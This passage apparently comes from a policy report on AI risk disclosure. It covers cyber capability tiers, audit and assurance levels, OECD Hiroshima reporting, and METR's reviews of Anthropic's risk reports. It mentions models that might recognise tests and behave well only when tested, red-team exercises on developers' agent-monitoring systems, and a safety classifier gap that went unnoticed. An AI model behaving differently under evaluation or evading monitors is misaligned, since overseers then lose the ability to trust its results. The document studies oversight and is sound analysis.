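A tier is also of little use until the company has decided how to respond when a model reaches it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out when version 2 was published that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI later had to settle many of them in a hurry. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra,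 and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold and described the safeguards it had added. OpenAI was sensible to start adding protections before it was certain of the classification, but it would have been better still to have them ready in advance.

### One test result under different schemes

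The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided an outside check in December. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI considers the results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a High rating, so the test separated the three models the same way as OpenAI's tiers.

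A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened [well-protected] real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

Zero Energy is good evidence for the second condition but weaker evidence for the first, because it tested the models on one simulated network rather than "many" real systems. The network also had no defenders watching it, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. This was the right choice for determining their tier, since OpenAI's threshold is about ability, but it means that the results do not measure the risk from the public versions.

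"Hardened" is the most difficult word to apply, because OpenAI's threshold does not specify how much protection makes a target hardened. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that it could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets. But its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI, however, reports successes against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI, Irregular and the institute may all be right about the targets they used. The Critical rating still looks well founded, given the results from OpenAI and the institute, but another company with the same evidence could have defended a High rating by applying Irregular's stricter standard.

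The result is hard to place in the other developers' schemes:

- **Google DeepMind:** The 2025 threshold depends on how much additional harm attackers could cause with the model. Zero Energy shows what a model can do alone, but not who would use it, how often, or what they could already do without it. The result would be a strong reason to investigate and could not settle the question.
- **Anthropic:** The 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the result would not have moved a model to another level, although the company could still have added safeguards. The answer may differ under the 2026 policy.
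- **Microsoft:** The result would clearly concern one of its three tracked capabilities. But its Hiroshima report does not explain where medium risk ends and high risk begins, so a reader could not choose between high and critical.

The same finding therefore has a fairly clear tier in one case, has no tier in another, and needs more information before it can be classified in the other two. A customer who saw one model rated "critical" and another with no cyber rating could easily conclude that the second was safer, even though the difference might come entirely from the companies' classification schemes.

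### One shared classification or many

This confusion is the best argument for a shared classification. If every company used the same domains and definitions, readers could see which risks each had left out, and "critical" would mean the same thing in every report. Naming a risk need not help an attacker because, as *Unmitigated?* points out, a company can acknowledge that AI security weaknesses matter to its business without describing its defences.

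The main objection to a single list of risks is that risks depend on what an organisation does with AI. The same study gives the example of a model that analyses images. A hospital that uses it to diagnose skin cancer could harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin. A retailer that uses it to inspect returned goods may lose money to fraudsters who learn to fool it. Neither organisation trained the model, so neither can address the underlying weakness the way its developer could. A single list that covered the hospital, the retailer and the developer would include many questions irrelevant to each, and they would probably answer many of them with boilerplate.

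The researchers propose a list in three parts. Every large company would report on a small core of risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. It would also report on risks to which its sector is especially vulnerable, and on risks it is responsible for because of its role in developing or using AI. A bank would report on cyberattacks because it is large and on fraud because it is a bank. If it deployed AI systems, it would also report on the risks of several agents interacting. Climate reporting is similar in that companies separate the emissions they produce directly from those of the goods and energy they buy and sell, and consult guidance for their own industry.

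This is a good compromise, but it may not shorten the list as much as one would hope. The experts rated each of the 100 largest companies on 23 of the 24 risks and put 813 of the 2,300 company-risk pairs in the "extremely vulnerable" class. If companies had to report every risk in that class, the sector part alone would contain about eight risks for the average company, almost three times as many as these companies now acknowledge, and someone would have to set priorities among them.

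Fixed lists also miss new dangers, as the G7's did with AI agents. Having each company write its own list has not solved this problem. Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks concentrate on the same few categories and that most contain almost no commitment to search for unknown risks. A shared list could do better if it ended with an open question about other dangers the company had found, and if its maintainers added recurring answers at each revision.

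Domains are the easiest part to share because they are only headings. A company can adopt them for its reports while keeping its own scheme for internal decisions. Shared thresholds are harder because tests go out of date. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected it to last much longer, but the Astra models solved it on their first attempt. A threshold defined as success on that test would already fail to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from its successor. A threshold defined in words lasts longer but leads to arguments about what "hardened" means. A standards body could reduce those arguments by publishing a definition of a hardened target and reviewing it every year.

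Tolerance is the hardest to agree on because it is a judgement about how much danger to impose on other people. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a billion-dollar attack, but they cannot determine from their expertise alone whether a 0.1 per cent chance per year is acceptable. Regulators make many such decisions in aviation and nuclear power, whereas AI companies mostly make their own, often without writing them down. A reporting framework could at least require each company to state its tolerance as a number or a concrete description, so that governments and the public could object before the model's release.

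## Who checks the reports, and what a check can show

A company that publishes its risk tolerance and thresholds may still report its results wrongly. The imaginary developer from earlier reported that Model M, version 3.1, wrote working attacks on one of 50 known software flaws, which was under the developer's limit of two. Suppose the true number was four. Whether anyone finds out depends on who checks the report and what evidence they see.

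### Seven kinds of check

The table runs roughly from the weakest kind of check to the strongest.

| Check | Evidence the checker sees | False statements that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Whatever the person signing already knows | Any that the signer believes, or is willing to lie about |
| Completeness check | The form | Any, provided the box has an answer in it |
| Internal audit | Potentially every record and every employee | Those that senior managers want to protect, unless the auditors can go over their heads |
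| Outside review of documents | What the company has written, sometimes including unpublished versions | Any that the documents repeat consistently |
| Outside testing of the model | How the model behaves in the tests | Most statements about the company, and any about abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Certification | Policies, interviews and a sample of records | Those about a model or team outside the sample |
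| Inspection by a regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Those that inspectors lack the time or skill to investigate |

Self-attestation would miss the developer's false score if the head of security believed it, and a completeness check would miss it either way. An internal auditor could find the error by opening the transcripts, but someone who read only the company's documents would probably miss it. An outside tester could repeat the test and get four, but she could not find out who had approved the model's release by testing it. A certifier might never look at Model M, while a regulator could demand the transcripts.

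Which check gives the best evidence depends on the claim. A certificate is better evidence than a month of testing the model for claims about who can stop a release, but much worse evidence for claims about whether the model can hack.

Insiders usually see the most, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Anthropic dealt with this sensibly by publishing two reviews of its first report on sabotage by its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Two Anthropic employees wrote one review and METR wrote the other, so readers could compare them.

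Outside testers often need the developer's help to interpret their results. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

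Testers can also attack a company's safeguards. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, on the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exposed new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found by reading the companies' policies.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For **reasonable assurance**, a practitioner collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion on whether the report is accurate. For **limited assurance**, she does less work, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and reports only whether she found a problem.

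A reasonable-assurance conclusion about Model M might read, "In our opinion, the reported test score is correct in all material respects." A limited-assurance conclusion would read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the reported score is materially wrong." An accountant who had interviewed the testers but opened few of the transcripts could honestly write the second sentence even if the true score was four and the report gave a different number.

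Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is a guarantee. If a company's only criterion is "as appropriate", extra checking cannot turn limited assurance into reasonable assurance.

### What the OECD checks

The Hiroshima framework provides neither level of assurance. When an organisation submits its report, it attests that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then confirms that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. According to the OECD, a country is eligible if it belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has endorsed the OECD's AI principles.

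The OECD may ask for supporting information that it will not publish, so it could look behind an answer if it wanted to. But it undertakes not to assess the substance of reports. It lists participants under a "HAIP Brand", which it describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate, and it may remove an organisation that:

- turns out not to be based in an eligible country
- has not completed the framework for more than a year
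- misses the deadline for supplying additional material
- acted out of line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge

Only the last of these grounds concerns whether a report is true, and the OECD has no routine way to discover a breach, so a journalist, a former employee or a regulator would have to supply the evidence. An organisation that made an honest mistake would also be safe, because it attests only to what it knows. A company that never checks its own red-teaming records therefore risks less than one that checks them and then misreports the result.

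The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* keeps the earlier attestation, checks and grounds for delisting. The OECD is more explicit on its current page of published reports, where it states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, and that organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy.

There is no public sign that the OECD has delisted anyone. In late November 2026 its page still showed nine organisations whose latest reports were more than a year old, including ai21 (March 2025), SoftBank (April 2025) and Amazon (October 2025). The page also serves as an archive, so an old report doesn't prove that its author still has the brand. Readers have to compare dates themselves to work out who has lapsed, even though lapsed reporting is the easiest of the four grounds for delisting to enforce.

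### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves much more checking, but it covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. Auditors examine whether the organisation has assessed its risks, chosen controls, assigned responsibility for them and corrected problems. They do not certify that a model is safe, and a company could follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the procedures allowed it.

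An organisation can seek a certificate for just one office or product line, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the service she is buying. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. Developers may release many models in that time, and the auditors will look closely at only some of them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Audit teams must understand AI systems and their particular risks, and certifiers must allow enough time for the audit. The general standard already bars a certifier from approving a management system it recently helped design. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against these rules, which gives customers some reason to trust a certificate from a certifier they don't know.

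A certifier could usefully check several answers in a Hiroshima report, such as who approves releases and how staff escalate incidents. When an organisation ticks version 2.0's box for recognised standards, the OECD could ask for the certificate's number, scope and expiry date. Anyone could then check these details with the certifier.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU code comes closer to checking the model itself. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. It may skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding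 whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators need expertise in the risk they assess, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must not depend on the company financially or operationally, or answer to its management. The company gives them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which prevents it from learning the questions and training its next model to pass.

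The company attaches any available evaluators' reports to its model report, subject to confidentiality, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it has to show that one of the exceptions applies. The AI Office can use these reports to compare the company's account of its model with the evaluators'. However, the company chooses the evaluators, and they test the model but don't necessarily check whether the company followed its own safety framework. An internal auditor may check that under Commitment 8, and the AI Office can investigate.

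### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

"Independently evaluated" can describe anything from a few days of testing to months of work inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers the difference. An audit at the lowest level takes weeks, focuses on particular systems and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the next level, auditors see much more non-public information and examine the whole company. The highest level involves continuous checking that could withstand a company's active attempts to deceive. Rival governments might require this level before they trusted a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

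These levels differ from the accountants' two mainly because they take deception into account. An ordinary auditor stays alert to fraud but works largely from records that the client supplies. Those records may not be enough when the client can alter a model after the audit but before release, or when the model behaves differently under test.

Staufer and colleagues proposed that each evaluation come with an "audit card" describing six features: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Throughout the card, the auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The 20 evaluation reports in the study scored lowest on integrity, which includes how the auditors were chosen and paid, with an average of 0.15 out of 2. Twelve reports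 gave some detail of the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background.

An auditor who disclosed that nobody had reviewed her work, and explained why, would get full marks for that item. A card can therefore help readers discount a weak audit, but it cannot improve the audit itself.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's second Risk Report is a good example because the review discloses most of what a card would require. In the 186-page report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

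Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. In outline, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely". It expects its safeguards to reduce the danger somewhat even if a model were misaligned. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

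An audit card for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, would look roughly like this:

| Feature | METR's October review |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Three named METR contributors |
| Subject | Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment was low |
| Method | A "relatively lightweight" assessment of the written argument |
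| Access | The internal version of the Risk Report, and no other evidence for this review |
| Integrity | METR takes no payment for such work; Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Review | Anthropic commented before publication; METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions |

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader of the published report could not have found this discrepancy.

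METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk in July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

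The disagreement matters because the risk may stay low as models improve if the safeguards are what keep it low. If it is low because the models are not yet capable enough, that reason will stop applying with some future model, and the company needs to know which one. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with the rating would miss the disagreement about why the risk is low.

Anthropic's claim about unknown misalignment is hard to assure because the arguments for it could fail together. Anthropic gives four, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that severe misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that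 recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine the alignment tests and, if earlier models had done the same, the argument from experience. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may be more aware of evaluations than it believes.

Because METR worked only from Anthropic's document, it could test the reasoning much better than the facts. The same Risk Report discloses that a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Before finding the gap, Anthropic could have reported that the safeguard was working, and a reviewer who read only its documents would have had little reason to doubt it.

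METR had more information for its first review a year earlier, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers and interviews. METR then had far greater access for the project it published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people.

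### Who pays, who belongs and who can end the audit

Auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason to please it. This is a serious problem for commercial certifiers, whose clients can choose another firm. Financial auditors have the same conflict, and governments have reduced it by setting independence rules and creating public bodies to inspect auditors' work. AI auditing mostly lacks such bodies.

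METR avoids the simplest conflict of interest because it does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them (METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*). It has other funding, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

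The point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that METR's staff are willing to disagree with the company, but it cannot show that Anthropic would keep giving them access after a seriously damaging finding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate, among other conditions, and names the consulting firm Accenture and the non-profit SecureBio as further evaluators. More evaluators would help with staffing, but they would all still need the company's invitation.

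A better remedy is for someone other than the company's managers to commission the check. *Anthropic Risk Report* by thezvi says that a trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Governments could go further by guaranteeing evaluators access in law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments might support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

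### Secret evidence

When an outside evaluator sees all the evidence but can publish little of it, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides what falls into the categories it may redact.

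Companies have secrets worth keeping, and evaluators can fail to protect them. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes no sensitive information was exposed. But a reviewer with confidential access can tell readers when the public version is misleading. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

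The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

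METR could also disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In an earlier review, METR (2026) read passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report and judged the cuts by four criteria. It would be better still for a neutral party to settle disputes over redaction, since the company has an interest in interpreting "sensitive" broadly.

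### Measuring what nobody can yet measure well

Some critics say audits are premature because no one can reliably measure alignment. Developers partly agree. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare.

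This is a good reason not to issue certificates of alignment, but checking is still worthwhile because an auditor can establish that a conclusion lacks support without being able to prove the opposite. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR accepted that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's case had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Auditors can also check many things that require no theory of alignment, such as whether monitors recorded a test attack or whether someone reviewed the logs on time.

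### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can become rituals. Organisations rearrange their work to produce evidence that auditors can inspect, and the inspection reassures everyone whether or not the work has improved. The same could easily happen at AI companies, which could hire people to write risk reports and others to review them while the teams that train models carry on as before. A sceptic could add that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low in May, October and November 2026, despite criticising the reasoning.

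A check is more than a formality if it can produce an unwelcome result and someone has to respond. METR's May review meets this standard at least in part, because METR (2026) followed it with an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, although a report is easier to change than a safeguard.

Anthropic's search for hacking incidents provides stronger evidence. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the incident that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. The arrangement exposed the gap without METR reading any transcripts, because Anthropic had to collect the evidence before sharing it.

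## Comparing reports across organisations and over time

Even if an auditor had confirmed every statement in two AI suppliers' reports, a hospital choosing between them might still be unable to tell how the suppliers differ. One company might have described its policies and the other its best model. They might have written their reports a year apart, or meant different things by "incident". An auditor can check each report separately, but buyers and researchers usually need to compare several.

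### Comparability, uniformity and consistency

Reports are comparable if a reader can see the real similarities and differences between them. The Conceptual Framework of the IFRS Foundation, whose standards many countries use for company accounts, distinguishes comparability from consistency and uniformity. Consistency means using the same methods for the same items, from one year to the next or from one company to another, which helps make reports comparable. Uniformity means that everyone reports in the same form, whether or not they are reporting the same thing. This can make reports harder to compare, because in comparable reports "like things must look alike and different things must look different".

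*Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a staff paper for the IASB, the board that writes the Foundation's standards, uses aircraft as an example. Two companies can both list "aircraft" among their assets, although one flies freight and the other passengers, or one flies long distances and the other short ones. The aircraft then lose value at different rates, so an investor needs to know both what the aircraft have in common and how each company uses them.

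AI reports can also be uniform but misleading. Suppose a form had a box for the number of days an organisation spent on red-teaming, and a laboratory entered 90 and an insurer 0. The answers would be in the same unit, but they would make the insurer look negligent even if it had built no model and had sensibly bought one that the laboratory had already tested.

Organisations don't all have to report in the same way, though. Some of the people whose views the IASB staff describe thought variety did little harm as long as each company explained enough for readers to tell whether items with the same name were the same. The staff found that media companies often listed "programming assets" in their accounts, but some did not explain whether the figure included inventories.

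### Five conditions for comparing two answers

Before comparing two answers to the same question, a reader should check five things. The examples are invented.

| Condition | A comparison that would mislead |
|---|---|
| Same unit | One laboratory describes how it tests all its models, and another describes how it tests its largest |
| Same period | One answer dates from before a company rewrote its safety policy, and the other from after |
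| Same terms | One company counts near misses as incidents and another does not, so the first appears to have more accidents |
| Same role | A developer reports months of testing, and a deployer reports none because its supplier does it |
| Known meaning for a blank | One company leaves out watermarking because it has none, and another because its product generates no content |

Differences between reports do much less harm when readers know about them. If a deployer leaves its testing section blank but names its supplier and explains that the supplier does the testing, a reader can look for the tests in the supplier's report. Without that explanation, the reader doesn't know how to adjust for the blank.

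### How many reports were in the first round?

Publications about the first round of Hiroshima reports give four different totals, mostly because organisations kept filing. According to its dated list, the OECD had published 19 reports by 23 April 2025, the total given in its *Shaping trustworthy AI* and in the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. TELUS Digital's report on 28 May brought the total to 20, the number in the OECD's main analysis of the round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA filed in October and November, and Bogen and colleagues read the resulting 24 reports. Infosys's report brought the total to 25 on 29 December.

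The OECD now states that its 2025 analysis covered 25 reports. This must be a mistake, since the analysis came out in September 2025, before the last five reports existed, and its abstract gives the total as 20. Percentages calculated from its counts would be wrong if they used 25 as the total.

### What the first round allowed readers to compare

The first reports often used different units of reporting. Bogen and colleagues classed 13 of the 24 as company-wide, ten as hybrids that combined documentation of particular models with broader policies, and one as centred on a model. Companies told the OECD that they had been unsure which kind of report to write, and whether to write as developers or deployers. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers, and the other ten took a mixed or different approach.

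Few pairs of reports are straightforward to compare. The 24 reports make 276 possible pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2). Both organisations wrote mainly as developers in 28 of those pairs, and mainly as deployers in 15. So only 43 pairs, or 16 per cent, clearly match on role, and some of those will not match on unit.

A report's length is a poor guide to its substance. Half the reports in the list compiled by Bogen and colleagues are 17 pages or shorter. A South Korean preparatory school filed 14 pages, while Anthropic filed ten. TELUS Digital filed 43, more than any company except Microsoft, but marked several sections "not applicable", saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

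Reports vary partly because organisations used links differently. About a third used them extensively, some to add detail to an answer and others to replace it. Larger companies with many published documents tended to link to them, whereas smaller ones answered in the form itself. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detailed answers, even though they have the most capacity to provide detail. This can make the developers of most interest to readers the hardest to compare from their reports alone.

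Some differences between reports also come from how organisations describe their work, and readers could mistake these for differences in how carefully they work. Telecommunications and IT services firms mostly described AI as one more item in their existing risk management, with its committees and legal reviews. Many smaller developers wrote in detail about testing and said little about governance. Figures and dates were also scarce, so a company that was planning a safeguard could look the same as one that had used it for years.

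The OECD's own analysis was more positive, though its staff also acknowledged that comparability was "sometimes limited". *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of that analysis, reports that larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Companies selling to consumers published documents about their models, whereas those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, so the lack of a public document is weaker evidence of non-disclosure for a business supplier than for a consumer company.

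The summary mostly gives its findings as "most", "many" or "a small number", which makes them hard to use as a baseline. Some are also too general to distinguish one organisation from another. For example, the OECD's earlier review of 19 reports found that every participant used several layers of measures to manage risk. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between suppliers.

In its press release for the analysis, the OECD (2025) described many organisations as developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The OECD had only one round of reports, so it had no earlier answers to compare them with. Its claim that the methods are becoming more sophisticated must rest on the organisations' own accounts of their progress or on evidence from elsewhere.

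Companies have reasons both to want and to resist better comparisons. Bogen and colleagues observe that a company with unusually good safeguards gains little from reporting if readers cannot see that its safeguards are better than its competitors', but a company may also resist changes that would expose its gaps. The first participants told the OECD that they wanted a shared glossary, structured answers and separate tracks for different roles, but they strongly opposed any ranking of their reports.

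### Microsoft and Anthropic on the same question

Microsoft and Anthropic gave very different answers to question 1.a of version 1, on how they define or classify risks. Microsoft described its risk levels, while Anthropic (2025) linked to its Transparency Hub. The table applies the five conditions to their answers.

| Condition | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Its most capable models | Not clear from the answer |
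| Period | April 2025 | Whenever the reader opens the linked page |
| Terms | Low, medium, high and critical risk, without the boundaries between them | None in the answer |
| Role | Model developer, among other roles | Model developer |
| Meaning of a gap | Bias is missing, but question 2.d covers it | Everything is missing, because it is on another page |

The companies' roles overlap, but the answers in their Hiroshima reports clearly meet none of the other conditions. A reader can't tell from them whether Microsoft and Anthropic classify risks differently. The reader would have had to compare the companies' 2025 safety frameworks directly to learn that Microsoft had a tier for cyberattacks while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

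Anthropic's answer to question 4.b, on training, would also be easy to compare. Anthropic says that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) during their induction. The answer covers who is trained, on what and how often, so a reader would immediately notice if another company trained only its engineers, or trained people only once.

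### The second round and the questions on agents

Version 2.0 was partly an attempt to fix these problems. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff article published on 23 November 2026, explains that version 2.0's mix of tick-boxes and free text lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The article draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Its results are early, and a longer analysis will include reports submitted up to 15 January 2027.

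The questions on AI agents are a good test of the new format. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, two OECD staff give these figures:

| What the organisations report | Number | Share of those with agents |
|---|---|---|
| They build or deploy agents | 26 of 31 | – |
| They have specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Their risk management covers agents across the lifecycle | 16 of 26 | 62% |
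| They assess the whole system as well as the model | 8 of 26 | 31% |

A whole-system assessment covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to, the work it supports and the setting in which it runs. In the case of the agent that pays refunds for online shops, testing the underlying model alone would not reveal that the firm had connected the agent to a payment system with no spending limit. One of the eight organisations that assess the whole system has fewer than ten employees. For each AI tool, it examines "which connectors and tools it can reach" and what the tool could do without a person acting. Its answer is better than those many large companies gave to the more general questions in 2025.

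These figures are more useful than the phrase "many organisations". A policymaker can see that most organisations with agents look for agent-specific risks, but that fewer than a third describe looking beyond the model. Using 26 as the denominator excludes the five organisations that have no agents to assess and would otherwise appear to be neglecting these risks.

The last row counts organisations that *describe* a whole-system assessment, so some of the other 18 may carry one out without having mentioned it. Every row also counts organisations equally, although the word "agents" covers very different activities. According to the OECD, these range from a handful of internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases.

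The 31 organisations also volunteered, so they presumably take more interest in reporting than most. The 77 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for AI companies in general.

### What a tick establishes

A tick means that an organisation claims, on the date of its report and to the best of its knowledge, to have a practice that fits the label. Readers can count how many organisations make the same claim and hold any of them to it later. A tick does not show how many models or products the practice covers, how often staff carry it out, when it began or whether it works.

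Question 1.d in version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire asked whether organisations used incident reports, including those of other organisations, to help identify risks. Anthropic answered "Yes", the equivalent of ticking a box, and did not use the optional space for explanation that followed yes-or-no questions. Another company could give the same answer because one employee had read about a competitor's accident in a newspaper. A reader could not tell from these answers how the two companies differ.

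An empty box is even harder to interpret. Many lists in version 2.0 carry the instruction "Please select all that apply". An organisation may leave a box empty because it doesn't have the practice, relies on a supplier for it, considers it irrelevant, prefers not to disclose it or calls it by another name. The OECD could remove most of this doubt by having organisations answer "yes", "no", "another organisation does this" or "not relevant to us" for each practice, though the form would take a little longer to complete.

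Descriptions help with comparison if they include the right details. Version 2.0 also has fields where organisations can name the tools and metrics they use, preferably from the OECD's own catalogue. Two companies that name the same metric have at least measured the same thing. A real comparison would also require their results and test conditions, which they do not have to publish when they name a metric.

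### Comparing 2025 with 2026

With a second round of reports, readers can start to look for change, but they have to allow for differences in the form and in who responded. Version 1 did not mention agents, so the 2026 figures on agents have no earlier counterpart. Other questions have new wording or new lists of options. A company that mentioned three kinds of testing in 2025 and ticked ten in 2026 may already have been doing all ten and recognised the other seven on the list.

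The OECD's list of reports also shows that 16 of the 25 organisations from 2025 were among the 31 in the second round. Nine had not returned, and 15 of the 31 were new. Nine of the 31 were French, compared with none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. If a practice is more common in the second round, the new respondents might account for the whole increase.

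A fairer comparison would follow the 16 organisations that reported twice, using only questions whose wording had barely changed. Percentages from such a small group would be imprecise, but a researcher could read the answers closely and note which had become more specific, less specific or simply different.

The IFRS Foundation accepts that a new standard may make accounts less comparable for a while if it makes them more useful in the long run, and that suitable disclosures can partly make up for the loss. By this reasoning, the OECD was right to replace a form that produced such uneven answers. Participants in the first round wanted annual updates to keep pace with new risks, but if the OECD rewrote the questions every year, readers could never track the answers to any of them for long. Keeping a core set of questions fixed would avoid this.

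It would also help if organisations marked the answers that had changed since their last report and explained why. Company accounts normally include figures for at least one earlier period, so investors can see what has changed without finding last year's accounts.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

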